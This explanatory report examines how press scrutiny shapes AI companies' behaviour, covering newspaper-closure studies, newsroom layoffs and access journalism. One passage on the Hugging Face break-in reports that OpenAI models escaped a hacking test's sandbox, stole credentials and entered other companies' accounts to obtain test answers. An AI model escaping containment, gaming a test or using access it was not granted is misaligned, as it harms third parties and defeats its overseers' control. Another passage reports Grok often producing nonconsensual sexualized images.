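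AI companies also use models internally that the public can't test, and they don't publish all their results. The evaluation group METR got a closer look at Anthropic than any reporter is likely to get. METR staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it got free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

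METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said the rate could easily be 1.3 or three times the earlier one. The report disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers could not examine most of the reasoning.

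Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, since competitors also read these reports, but the public cannot check whether each deletion was necessary. Readers know about the redactions only because METR had kept the right to disclose them and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence.

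METR had also read a private version of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) pointed out that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to two.

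In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A reporter with only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

METR learns much more than reporters do about what AI models do inside a company, but it depends on the company's permission. When METR (2026) summarized its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, it wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. A news organization would rarely accept such terms, and it can publish what it learns without asking the company.

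#### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first public account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, came from the company itself rather than from a reporter or a leak. On July 16, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had entered its network, stolen credentials and moved through several groups of its computers over a weekend. Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know whose model was responsible.

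Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models had carried out the attack. During a test of hacking ability, they escaped the test's isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. OpenAI said its security team had also noticed the unusual activity. OpenAI might have told the public anyway, but it had much less choice once another company had disclosed the attack and called the police.

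Reporters then had to explain the incident largely from what the two companies had published. In late July, a reporter for Fortune (2026) described reading Hugging Face's 23-page report, while OpenAI's fuller account was still weeks away. By then OpenAI had widened its review and found that its models had entered a few more accounts on other companies' services, some during separate tests. It was still notifying the owners of those services, some of whom may not have known about the access.

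## Does press scrutiny change how companies behave?

The best evidence comes from American towns that lost their newspapers, and it concerns ordinary businesses rather than AI companies. If reporters restrain companies, companies should behave worse after the local paper closes. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter) tests this using the closures of 33 daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015.

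### Factories and stores near a closed newspaper

Heese and colleagues studied penalties that 44 federal agencies had imposed on publicly traded companies. More than half of the violations concerned workplace safety, and others included pollution, job discrimination and fraud against the government. The records show where each violation happened, so the researchers could link it to a particular store, mine or factory. The newspaper closures affected 1,357 of these facilities in 49 counties.

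For each affected facility, the study compared the three years after the closure with the three years before. It then subtracted the change at facilities in same-state counties where no newspaper had closed. This difference-in-differences design removes the effect of anything that changed across the whole state, such as a recession or a stricter regulator.

Relative to the other facilities, those near a closed newspaper had 1.1% more violations and 15.2% higher penalties. Heese and colleagues inferred that closures lead to violations with higher penalties. But the gap between the two figures may come from the way they calculated them. They used the logarithm of one plus the number of violations, and the logarithm of one plus the penalty in dollars. In most years a facility has no violations at all. If it goes from none to one, with a typical penalty of $15,000, the logarithms rise by:

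- ln(2) ≈ 0.69 for violations
- ln(15,001) ≈ 9.6 for penalties

The second increase is about 14 times the first, and 15.2% is about 14 times 1.1%. Both results may therefore reflect the same change: roughly 1.6 extra violations a year for every 100 facilities, on top of an average of about 16. That would be about a 10% increase in violations, with no change in how serious each one is.

A failing local economy might close newspapers and also push businesses to cut corners, so Heese and colleagues tested whether this explained the rise in violations. The rise remained when they compared facilities of the same company in the same year. It was concentrated in counties with few other newspapers, and in large companies and those that local papers had covered most, whereas a slump should affect obscure companies too. Violations also rose after closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a website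 that took classified advertising from newspapers but had no obvious effect on factory safety.

Together these tests make a local slump an unlikely explanation. But the comparisons by company size and coverage are statistically weaker than the main result, and 33 closures is a small sample.

### Violations that nobody caught

Recorded violations are an imperfect measure of misconduct, because they also depend on how hard the authorities look. If reporters used to tip off regulators, closing a newspaper could reduce recorded violations even while actual misconduct rose. Heese and colleagues therefore think their estimates are probably too low.

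The opposite error is also possible, since regulators might inspect more often after a newspaper closes. The researchers checked workplace-safety inspections and found no significant change. They also looked at toxic releases, which factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency whether or not an inspector visits. In a sample of 862 facilities, releases rose by about 18.3% after a closure, which more frequent inspections are very unlikely to explain. However, these releases are often legal, and the companies report the figures themselves.

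*When Spotlights Fade* (Li, Peng and Zhang, 2025) found a similar effect on individual workers, using the records of about 950,000 American financial advisers and 247 newspaper closures. After a closure, advisers in the affected counties became 19% more likely to commit misconduct, relative to the average rate. Those who committed misconduct also became less likely to lose their jobs, which suggests that local coverage had made misconduct riskier. The effect was larger in counties with more elderly or less educated residents, who may find it harder to check an adviser's history.

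Frontier AI companies get most of their scrutiny from national and specialist outlets, so evidence about a national newspaper is more relevant to them than evidence about local ones. According to *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Firm Behavior*, companies near Boston became more likely to misstate their finances after The Wall Street Journal closed its bureau there in 2009. This evidence comes from one city shortly after a financial crisis, but it fits the research on local papers.

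*How Economic Forces Undermine Newspapers' Role in Holding Businesses Accountable*, from the Journal of Management Studies, reports a study of over 1,500 companies in 29 countries in which wider newspaper readership reduced corporate lawbreaking only modestly. The effect could disappear where the culture put strong pressure on people to succeed, or where commercial interests had more influence over the media.

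These studies also mostly count violations of laws that agencies already enforce. An AI company that cuts a voluntary safety test may not break any law, so if a story about it is to have an effect, someone other than a regulator has to put pressure on the company.

### When coverage encourages managers

Losing a newspaper can also make managers more cautious. Cha, Chiou and Wu (2026), in *When the Watchdog Leaves, the Empire Shrinks*, found that chief executives overinvested less after a local newspaper near their headquarters closed. They made fewer and smaller acquisitions, and the drop was largest for cash deals.

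The researchers' explanation is that newspapers also inform investors and lenders. When they know less about a company, it has more trouble raising money, and its executives worry more about how a failed deal would affect their careers. A newspaper may therefore discourage a factory manager from ignoring safety rules while making it easier for the chief executive to buy a rival.

Kim, Stice and colleagues (2021), in *Stop the Presses! Or Wait, We Might Need Them*, found that companies near newspapers that closed or laid off staff paid higher dividends. They interpreted the higher dividends as a remedy for weaker monitoring, because managers can't waste money already paid to shareholders.

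Coverage also rewards companies for good works. *When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On* followed American companies from 1996 to 2014, as newspapers closed, merged or stopped printing daily in 76 counties. The researchers, including Michael Bednar of the University of Illinois, interviewed 22 local journalists and 20 executives, and both groups described newspapers as a source of recognition as well as scrutiny. A banking executive said his company sent a press release whenever it distributed home kits, because "we want the community to know we are serving them".

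A company that loses both scrutiny and recognition could do less good, because nobody is watching, or more, to win attention elsewhere. On average, companies' social-responsibility scores rose by 0.35 points after a newspaper declined. The score is the number of good practices a ratings firm credits to the company minus the number of bad ones, and the average company had 1.3 good practices. Scores rose most at companies with plenty of national newspaper coverage and fell slightly at those with little. The press release from the publisher, INFORMS, *Is the Decline of Newspapers Taking the Pressure Off* (2026), oversimplifies these findings by answering the question in its title with "Yes".

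A higher score doesn't prove better conduct. If ratings firms learn about bad practices partly from newspapers, a closure could raise the score by hiding some of those practices. After closures, companies also issued more press releases about their good works. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that companies, especially large ones with good reputations, were more likely to exaggerate their environmental performance after a newspaper closed.

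Publicity could affect AI companies in both ways too. Fear of a damaging story might stop an executive from skipping a safety test. Excited coverage of a new model might help the company raise money to build the next one faster. Praise for a safety announcement might encourage real safety work or only more announcements. None of these studies measured such effects at AI companies.

### A fund that promoted stories about Russian companies

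Newspaper closures show what happens when scrutiny in general declines. Researchers who study whether a particular story changed a particular decision face another problem, because reporters may choose scandals that are already big enough to make the company change course without the story.

Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008), in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, found a way around this in Russia. Between 1999 and 2002, an investment fund lobbied foreign journalists to write about companies that mistreated their shareholders. The researchers' method worked as follows:

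1. The fund had a financial reason to publicize abuses at companies whose shares it owned.
2. It already held many of those shares before the abuses in question took place.
3. Its holdings at the start of the period therefore predict some of the later coverage, whatever the seriousness of each abuse.
4. The researchers used only the coverage that those holdings predict to estimate the effect on the company's decision.

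"The Corporate Governance Role of the Media: Evidence from Russia" examines how press coverage affected Russian companies accused of abusing their shareholders. Hermitage, an investment fund with shares in Russian companies, had urged journalists to report on the abuses. Coverage in the British and American press made a company more likely to reverse the abuse. This is better evidence than a list of scandals followed by apologies, but the finding could still be wrong if Hermitage chose companies that were easier to influence, or if its private lobbying changed their decisions. The study also shows that a self-interested source can help produce a useful result.

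But negative coverage does not always change how companies behave. Heese and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Core, Guay and Larcker, which found that American companies did not change executive pay in response to press coverage. A Russian company that needed foreign investors may have had more to lose from a bad story than an American chief executive whose board supported the pay package.

### From a story to a change

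Press scrutiny probably changes a frontier AI company's behavior fastest by angering its staff, because skilled researchers are scarce and competitors will hire them. OpenAI employees raised concerns about their exit agreements after Vox's first report, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). That story concerned their own money, so they had more reason to complain than they would about a risk to strangers. Scrutiny works more slowly through recruitment, and the effect is harder to report because an applicant who reads about a scandal and joins a competitor leaves no resignation letter to quote.

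Customers can easily switch chatbots, but one person's departure has almost no effect on the company. Customers therefore have reason for rational apathy too, unless a news story makes them think the product is bad for them. A business with a large contract has more influence, and its lawyers may insist on answers.

Press scrutiny puts less pressure on a private company through its investors than on a listed one. A private company has fewer investors, they often can't sell quickly, and there may be no daily share price to fall. They may also have learned the bad news in a private briefing before it was published. A listed company faces analysts, short sellers and thousands of shareholders who can sue if it misled them. Share prices fell when reporters exposed the accounting frauds that Miller studied, and a drop like that also hurts employees who own shares.

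Shareholders in a listed company can't remove a founder who controls most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. At Anthropic, outside shareholders can't outvote the seven people who together hold a narrow majority of the votes. A safety failure that costs the company nothing may not move the share price.

Governments can act against both private and listed companies, and they have powers that reporters lack. One day after Reuters revealed Meta's internal rules for chatbots in August 2025, Senator Josh Hawley told the company to preserve its records and give documents to Congress. He complained in his letter that Meta had "made retractions only after this alarming content came to light" (Hawley, 2025). Four days later, Senator Schatz's office (2025) published another letter to Meta, which cited two Reuters stories in its footnotes. In Canada, ministers summoned OpenAI after The Wall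 Street Journal's report on the Tumbler Ridge killer and threatened to change the law quickly if the company did not improve, according to *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* (Osman, 2026).

Lawyers also use press reports. In the week of the Journal's report, the law firm Edelson published *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, which retold the Journal's findings for Canadian families. A firm that profits from lawsuits has an interest in making the company look bad, but a lawsuit can force the company to hand over documents that the reporters never saw. Cases take years, so litigation rarely explains a change that a company makes within days of a story.

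### What AI companies did after exposure

The table compares five cases, with delays counted from the first major report.

| Exposure | Company's response | Delay | Did a practice change? | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements (May 2024) | Apology, then release of most former staff | 1 day, then 6 days | Yes | Staff complaints |
| Computing power for OpenAI's safety team (May 2024) | No reply to the reporter | None | No known change | OpenAI was already closing the team |
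| Meta's chatbot rules (August 2025) | Deleted passages when Reuters asked about them, then added limits for teenagers | Before publication, then 15 days | Yes, at least temporarily | Senators and an outside safety test |
| Sexualized images by xAI's chatbot, Grok (January 2026) | Limits for non-paying users, then for everyone | 6 days, then 11 days | Partly | Victims, researchers and regulators |
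| OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge killer's account (February 2026) | New commitments on contacting police | 6 days | The main change came before the story | The killings and the threat of new laws |

The exit agreements are the most convincing case. OpenAI had used the equity threat for about five years, then said it would stop within a week of Vox's first report. Staff had noticed the clause before the story, so the company might have removed it eventually, but it had shown no hurry to do so. The wider release also came only after Vox published the signed documents, which made the first apology look inadequate.

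Meta deleted the passages that allowed romantic chats with children after Reuters asked about them and before the story appeared, so the reporters almost certainly prompted that change. The cause of its later limits is less clear, because many people were pressing the company at once. On August 29, 2025, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid flirting with minors or discussing self-harm with them, and would temporarily limit teenagers' access to some AI characters (Reuters, 2025). Common Sense Media (2025), which rates technology for families, had published a harsh assessment of Meta's chatbot the day before. One day is a short time to plan such changes, so the Reuters investigation two weeks earlier and the senators' letters are more likely causes, though Common Sense Media may have told Meta about its findings before publishing them.

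The press deserves less of the credit for exposing Grok's sexualized images, because anyone on the social network X could see them and users were already complaining when news outlets began to cover them. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, wrote on January 3 that a "deluge of complaints" had followed the feature's release. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, then examined over 20,000 images generated by Grok. More than half showed people in "minimal attire", and 2% of the people appeared to be minors, DW reported. Britain's media regulator and California's attorney general both announced investigations before xAI restricted the feature for everyone.

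In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had relaxed its rules for contacting police months before the Journal's report, so a simple before-and-after comparison would give the wrong answer. The report probably influenced the later commitments indirectly, since O'Leary linked them partly to a meeting that ministers called after the story appeared.

These five cases are not a fair sample, because people remember a scandal that forced a company to back down more readily than a story the company ignored. The report on computing power is one such ignored story, and there may be many others.

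### A new rule is not always a new practice

A company can revise a document without changing its conduct, and even a change in conduct may not make anyone safer. For example, on January 9, xAI limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, which was supposed to make abusers easier to identify. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Fortune (2026) that people could easily give false details and use temporary payment methods. Five days later, the company restricted all users.

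Reporters then tested whether the restrictions worked. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters asked Grok to make sexualized images of people who, they told it, had not consented. Grok's public posts had improved, but the chatbot often still complied. Malwarebytes, a security company, summarized the results:

- In the first round, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%.
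- In a later round, it did so for 29 of 43, or 67%.

The rate fell, but chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. Reuters also had no comparable test from before the restrictions, so its figures can't show how much the restrictions helped, only that the problem remained. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, which suggests that xAI could have done more.

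Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported that a think tank had also found that most of a set of Grok images from mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. This is weaker evidence of abuse because an explicit image may show a fictional person or someone who consented.

Meta deleted passages from its chatbot rules, but the deletion alone does not show that it trained the chatbots differently. The risk to teenagers fell only if the chatbots behaved better in long conversations and the teenagers did not move to a worse service. To establish that, researchers would need repeated tests and information about how teenagers use chatbots.

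The practice on exit agreements clearly changed, because former employees received written releases. The effect on AI safety is much less direct, because someone with a useful warning must still decide to speak, the warning must not depend on confidential information, and the company or a regulator must respond. Looser rules for contacting police reduce violence only if OpenAI reports the right people and officers can intervene. If most of the extra reports concern harmless users, the new rules could do more harm than good.

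### Misconduct that never happens

Heese and colleagues could compare facilities that had lost a newspaper with others that had not. Researchers can't make a similar comparison for frontier AI companies, because there are only a few, the same outlets cover them all, and they differ in products, managers and legal duties. If every company improves after a scandal at one of them, the story may have frightened the rest, but new technology or a new law could also explain the improvement.

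The most valuable effect of reporting may also be the hardest to see. Suppose that an AI company could save $5 million by skipping a safety test, and that exposure would cost it $50 million in lost staff and customers. A self-interested company skips the test if:

chance of exposure × $50 million < $5 million

If a test costs $5 million and being exposed for skipping it would cost $50 million, a company saves money on average by skipping the test only when the chance of exposure is below 10%. If managers think the chance is 12%, the expected cost of skipping is $6 million, so they run the test. Reporters then find no scandal, and no published story shows that press scrutiny affected the decision. If newsroom layoffs later cut the chance to 8%, the expected cost falls to $4 million and the company skips the test. The public would find out in only eight of 100 such cases.

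The number of published scandals is a poor measure of how much misconduct the press prevents. Fear of exposure can lead managers to hide misconduct better, by writing less down or telling fewer colleagues. A year without scandals could mean that AI companies behaved well, that they became more secretive, or that fewer reporters were investigating them.

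## How do shrinking newsroom budgets limit this scrutiny?

American newspapers employed more than 450,000 people in 1990 and about 78,800 in December 2025, according to *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* (2026), which analyzed preliminary federal figures. The count includes all newspaper employees, not just reporters, and leaves out journalists who moved to newsletters or online outlets. But layoffs in 2026 also affected investigative journalists, and some of the newsrooms that cut jobs had broken important stories about AI companies.

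### Jobs, closures and revenue

The table combines the federal figures with two other counts. One is a running list of layoffs in the trade publication Press Gazette, *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (Tobitt, 2026). The other is the annual count of local newspapers by Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism. Its latest results appear in Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), and Poynter (2025) reported the previous year's closures.

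| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at American newspapers | 85,700 (December 2024) | 78,800 (December 2025) |
| Journalism job cuts in Britain and the United States | At least 3,875 (2024) | At least 3,434 (2025) |
| American newspaper closures | 136 (2025 report) | 170 (2026 report) |
| American counties with no local news source | 212 (2025 report) | 238 (2026 report) |

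The rise in closures is probably smaller than it looks. The 170 closures took place between July 2025 and August 2026, a period of up to 14 months. Over 14 months, that is a rate of about 146 a year, compared with 136 the year before. The figures also include newspapers that merged with others. New outlets replace some of what disappears, and Medill's researchers identified 287 local startups between 2022 and 2026, according to Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026).

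Industry analysts expect newspaper revenue to fall by about 5% in 2026, and the price of newsprint rose by nearly 18% in a year. Changes like these can make a newspaper with a thin profit margin unprofitable. Suppose that a weekly has $1 million in revenue and $950,000 in costs, including $95,000 for newsprint. A 5% fall in revenue would eliminate its $50,000 profit, and the higher newsprint price would then leave it with a loss of about $17,000.

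Large news organizations also cut jobs in 2026. By late June, the Associated Press had shed 60 editorial staff, CBS News had announced about 66 layoffs, and the BBC planned to eliminate about 2,000 jobs. Any total for the year depends heavily on how many of the BBC's cuts would affect its news division, which Tobitt could not say. In September, the newspaper chain McClatchy laid off more than 90 journalists and other news workers, about 30% of its unionized staff, according to the Associated Press' *For U.S. newspapers, tough summer draws to a close* (2026).

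### The Washington Post

The Washington Post, which broke the story of the whistleblower complaint against OpenAI, laid off a third of its employees in February 2026. It eliminated its sports section, books coverage and several foreign bureaus, Bauder (2026) reported. *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* reports that more than 300 journalists lost their jobs. According to a union statement quoted by Washingtonian (2026), the paper had already shrunk by more than 400 people in three years.

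Matt Murray, the Washington Post's executive editor, told staff that technology would be one of the paper's coverage areas, but the technology desk probably still lost people in the layoffs. Folkenflik (2026), in *Bezos cuts one-third of Washington Post workforce*, reported that the cuts affected every part of the newsroom, and Reuters' *Jeff Bezos's Washington Post guts staff, shrinks news coverage* (2026) described a recorded staff call in which managers said the same.

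An owner such as Jeff Bezos can cover a newspaper's losses, but this funding is less secure than revenue from readers because one person can decide to end it.

### Fewer journalists, fewer investigations?

A newspaper can lose half its staff and publish as many investigations as before if it cuts other work first. To find out what newspapers had actually done, the Stanford researchers Eray Turkel, Gregory Martin and Shoshana Vasserman tried to measure the investigations themselves. Kang (2021), in *What an Analysis of 6 Million Articles Reveals*, described their method:

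1. They collected 5.9 million articles that 50 American newspapers published between 2010 and 2020. All 50 had a record of investigative work.
2. They looked for signs of investigation in each article, such as the word "corruption", references to court records or freedom-of-information releases, and whether the article belonged to a series.
3. They measured each article's influence by checking whether later stories mentioned it or took up the same subjects and wording.
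4. They used about 1,000 prize-winning investigative articles to train a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. It then scored the rest by how investigative they appeared to be.

Only 1% to 2% of newspaper articles are investigative, which makes it hard for the program to identify them without errors. Suppose that 1,500 of 100,000 articles are investigative, and the program finds them all but also wrongly selects 1% of the other 98,500. Its list would contain 2,485 articles, of which 985, or about 40%, are not investigative. If the error rate stayed steady, researchers could still see a trend, but any single year's total would be unreliable.

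The number of investigative articles stayed fairly stable for most of the decade, although Martin had expected a steep decline. The number fell markedly from 2019, around the time of a wave of layoffs. The Austin American-Statesman, for example, published more than 15 investigative articles a month before a national chain bought it in 2018, but later published only two a month.

Newspaper employment fell by 57% between 2008 and 2020, but editors seem to have protected investigations for years while cutting other work. However, the study followed only newspapers that survived the decade, so it missed the investigations lost when other papers closed.

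The study's first year came just after the recession of 2008–09, during which entries to a major American award for investigative reporting fell by 34.1%. Some newspapers may have just stopped paying to enter contests, but a drop that large suggests they were also doing less investigative work. If so, output in the 2010s was stable at a level the recession had already reduced. Tofel, the ProPublica cofounder, told the Local News Initiative that another recession would soon bring "an enormous number of failures".

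The late decline is also a little uncertain, because layoffs leave fewer reporters to write follow-up stories, which could lower an article's score even if the original reporting was just as good. But this would hardly explain a fall as large as the one in Austin. The study ends in 2020, and nobody seems to have repeated it for later layoffs.

### Why investigations are easy to cut

McClatchy cut investigative staff in 2026. The Associated Press reported that the layoffs included the only two investigative reporters at The Charlotte Observer and a team that covered government accountability at The Kansas City Star. In an internal memo explaining the decision, Greg Farmer, the chain's executive vice president of local news, wrote that McClatchy had kept investing in local reporters for five years because it believed this would strengthen its business, and had then measured the results. "We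 cannot continue investing where subscriber interest does not support the investment," he concluded.

Farmer's test makes sense for a company that needs money, but subscriber interest does not measure the spillover benefit to people who never subscribed.

Investigations are expensive and may yield nothing. A finished story usually needs a legal review, which adds to the cost, and its subject may sue even if every word is true. An outlet with little cash may drop a sound story because it can't afford to defend it in court.

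Investigative reporting jobs are tempting to cut because the savings come before readers notice the loss. A layoff reduces the payroll almost at once, while the paper may still have several finished investigations to publish. Subscribers would notice a missing sports section the next day, but they see no gap in investigations for months, and even then they don't know which scandals went unreported.

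### What ten reporters could have done

Hamilton's figures for The News & Observer's 2008 series on killings by people on probation imply that a reporter cost roughly $69,000 a year. A tenth of the series' net benefits, about $6.2 million, would have paid for more than 90 reporters for a year. Wages have risen since then, so the cost per reporter would be higher now.

At $69,000 each, a newspaper that lays off ten reporters saves $690,000 a year. If an investigation takes one person six months, which was the average for the prize entries Hamilton studied, each reporter could complete two a year. The number of investigations lost is:

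reporters laid off × 2 × share of their time spent on investigations

| Share of time spent on investigations | Investigations lost per year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 5% | 1 |

The saving is the same in every row of the table, so we can't learn much about lost scrutiny from a count of layoffs unless we also know what the reporters did. If the two investigative reporters whom The Charlotte Observer laid off both worked full time on investigations, the paper lost about four six-month projects a year from those layoffs alone.

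Large projects need more than one person's time. Six months of a reporter's pay would be about $34,500, but the probation series cost more than six times as much. A cut of $690,000 would remove only three projects that size, although each might matter more than a smaller one. Fewer layoffs than that cut implies may also be enough to stop a large project. If it needs a reporter, a data specialist and an editor, laying off the data specialist can lose the paper the whole story.

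The 90 journalists and news workers whom McClatchy laid off would have cost about $6.2 million a year at the older rate. By Hamilton's estimate, the probation series that The News & Observer published under McClatchy's ownership produced ten times that amount in public benefits.

### The few newsrooms that investigate AI companies

Large or national outlets such as Vox, Fortune, the Financial Times, The Wall Street Journal and Reuters broke the main stories about conduct inside frontier AI companies, not local newspapers. The closure of a local weekly therefore probably doesn't reduce what the public learns about how OpenAI, for example, tests its models.

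Some of these national outlets have healthier finances than the rest of the industry. Abdullahi's *Restructuring in the AI Era* contrasts the Post's layoffs with the growing digital subscriptions of The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. Even so, Tobitt's list for 2026 includes layoffs at the Journal and at Vox Media, which publishes Vox.

Lists of layoffs can also make the decline look worse than it is, because they seldom record hiring. Future, a British publisher, proposed cutting 45 editorial jobs at technology titles such as TechRadar and Tom's Guide, but also planned 15 new roles, for a net loss of 30. A newspaper that dismisses a theater critic and hires an AI reporter appears on such a list only for the dismissal. Several large outlets may well have more people covering AI than three years ago. Nobody appears to keep a regular count of reporters who investigate AI companies,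 so it is unclear whether their number is rising or falling.

Because so few newsrooms do this work, a decision by one owner or editor can have a large effect. How large depends on how hard the story is to find. Suppose that six outlets investigate AI companies and each has the same independent chance of uncovering a particular piece of misconduct. Two of them then drop the subject:

| Each outlet's chance | Chance that at least one of six finds it | Chance that at least one of four finds it |
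|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88% | 76% |
| 3% | 17% | 11% |

The four remaining outlets will probably still report a story that is easy to find, but the already small chance that the public learns of a hard-to-find one falls by about a third. Cuts are therefore likely to do the least damage to coverage of famous executives' quarrels and the most to coverage of problems that only a few employees know about.

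The real loss could be larger, because a new reporter can't immediately replace an experienced one. An engineer who took a year to trust one reporter may not call a stranger when that reporter loses their job. The new reporter also has to learn enough about AI to recognize a misleading test result. But a reporter who moves to another outlet or starts a newsletter can keep their sources, although a newsletter may have no lawyer to review the story.

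### Where local losses matter more

AI companies also depend on local government decisions, because the data centers that train and run their models need land, electricity and often tax breaks. The Local News Initiative named data centers among the pressing issues in Illinois communities that no longer have local news. Newspaper closures there left a 130-mile stretch of five counties with essentially no local journalism. The Southern Illinoisan, a regional newspaper in Marion, has three news reporters to cover an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined.

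An AI company's agreement with a rural county can be easier to investigate than its models. Freedom-of-information laws usually cover local governments, and officials often have to vote in public, whereas a reporter can't demand a private company's safety tests. But somebody has to know about the vote, attend the meeting and request the documents, and a technology reporter in San Francisco who knows the company's models well may know nothing about the agreement.

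Public agencies that buy AI systems raise the same problem. A police department might use one to identify suspects, or a school district might use one to flag students at risk of harming themselves. Mistakes would affect local people, and the first sign of them might be a complaint at a school board meeting. According to the union that represents McClatchy's journalists, the 2026 layoffs left Tacoma, Washington, without a dedicated reporter for city hall, the county government or local schools. The Miami Herald lost its city hall reporter.

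National reporters can still investigate a local contract when it becomes a scandal, but they often learn of it from local coverage. A national outlet is unlikely to spend six months on a school district with 4,000 students. If 500 districts buy the same faulty system, the total harm could be large even though no single case interests a national editor.

### How AI changes the budget

AI may be making the revenue problem worse. Someone who wants to know what a newspaper found can ask a chatbot or read the AI summary above the search results. A reader who is satisfied with that answer doesn't visit the newspaper's site, so the newspaper can't show them an advertisement or sell them a subscription. Other outlets have always been free to repeat the facts in a story, but AI can do so for each reader on request.

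Traffic to local newspapers' websites has fallen by 50%, according to Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). The fall took four years, according to a Japanese summary of the figures (久遠, 2026). McClatchy lost 39% of its unique visitors and 17% of its paid digital subscribers in one year, according to a recording of a staff meeting cited in Keierleber's *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (2026).

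These figures don't isolate the effect of AI. People may also visit less because social networks show them fewer links to news, or because a paper with fewer reporters has less worth reading. An unnamed person close to McClatchy's executives told The New York Times that the layoffs were not about AI. That could be true in the sense that software did not take over the reporters' work, even if AI helped shrink the audience that paid for it.

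AI can also lower the cost of reporting, but the savings are modest beside a large loss of subscribers. A program that searches 20,000 pages for a name or a repeated payment can save a reporter weeks, and a small newsroom no longer needs a data specialist for every project. Suppose a 1,000-hour investigation includes 300 hours of reading documents. AI cuts the reading to 60 hours, and the reporter spends another 40 hours checking its work. The paper saves 200 hours, or about $6,900 at $69,000 for a 2,000-hour year. If it has 50,000 digital subscribers paying $100 a year and loses 17% of them, its annual revenue falls by $850,000. It would need more than 120 such investigations a year to make up the loss, and Hamilton thought The News & Observer could manage about three.

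A newspaper could save much more by automating its routine work, but its owner may not spend the savings on reporting. McClatchy's executives told staff that the company now used AI in almost every part of its business, including legal review. Its chief operating officer, Jeff Dorsey, said one aim was to "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat". The company is also launching websites about true crime, college sports, the outdoors and life on the southern coast. Kristine Sherred, a reporter at its Tacoma paper and a union leader, told Keierleber that the plan did not seem to fit "the mission of journalism".

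Cheaper document analysis should help most with subjects that have plenty of public records, such as county budgets and police contracts. It helps less with frontier AI companies, where reporters usually struggle more to persuade someone to hand over the documents. Reporters who obtain leaked files must also be careful about which software they use to analyze them, because uploading an AI company's internal memo to its own chatbot could give the company a copy before the story runs.

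## How does reliance on company access affect coverage?

A newsroom that can't afford long investigations has more reason to use what AI companies offer for free, such as an interview with an executive, a briefing before an announcement, a few days with an unreleased model, or a quick answer on deadline. Access journalism is reporting that depends on this kind of help, which a company can withdraw at any time.

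Many briefings come with an embargo, meaning the reporter sees the material early and promises not to publish before a set time. If a company releases a 200-page safety report at 10 a.m. and a reporter wants to publish by noon, the reporter has 36 seconds to read each page. A copy sent two working days earlier would allow nearly five minutes a page and would probably make the article better. But the company decides who gets an early copy, and some embargoes forbid reporters from showing the material to anyone else, so the first articles appear without independent comment.

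### The cheapest version to publish

Oscar Gandy, an American communications scholar, introduced the idea of the information subsidy in his 1982 book *Beyond Agenda Setting*. He argued that organizations gain influence by lowering the cost of the information they want others to use. In a newsroom, the subsidy is ready-made material that a company gives reporters for free, such as a press release with quotations, charts and a demonstration video. This makes the company's version of a story the cheapest to publish.

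A reporter paid $69,000 a year costs about $35 an hour. Turning an announcement about a new safety test into an article might take two hours, or $69. Finding people who worked on the test, and outside experts to assess it, might take 40 hours, or $1,380. The article based on the announcement costs one-twentieth as much, and every sentence in it may be true, but the public doesn't learn what the reporter would have found in the other 38 hours.

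### What a critical story costs the reporter

Access also gives a company something to take away. Suppose that access to an AI company is worth 10 points this month to a reporter, counting the articles, readers and career benefits it brings. The reporter values each later month at 90% of the one before, since the future is uncertain. If a critical story would end the access from next month, the total loss is:

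9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 90

If a story is worth 60 points to a self-interested reporter and publishing it would cost the reporter access worth 90, the reporter doesn't publish it. But if the company needs the outlet to reach its readers and would soon restore half the access, the loss falls to 45 and the reporter publishes. In this example, the reporter publishes whenever the company would restore more than a third of the access.

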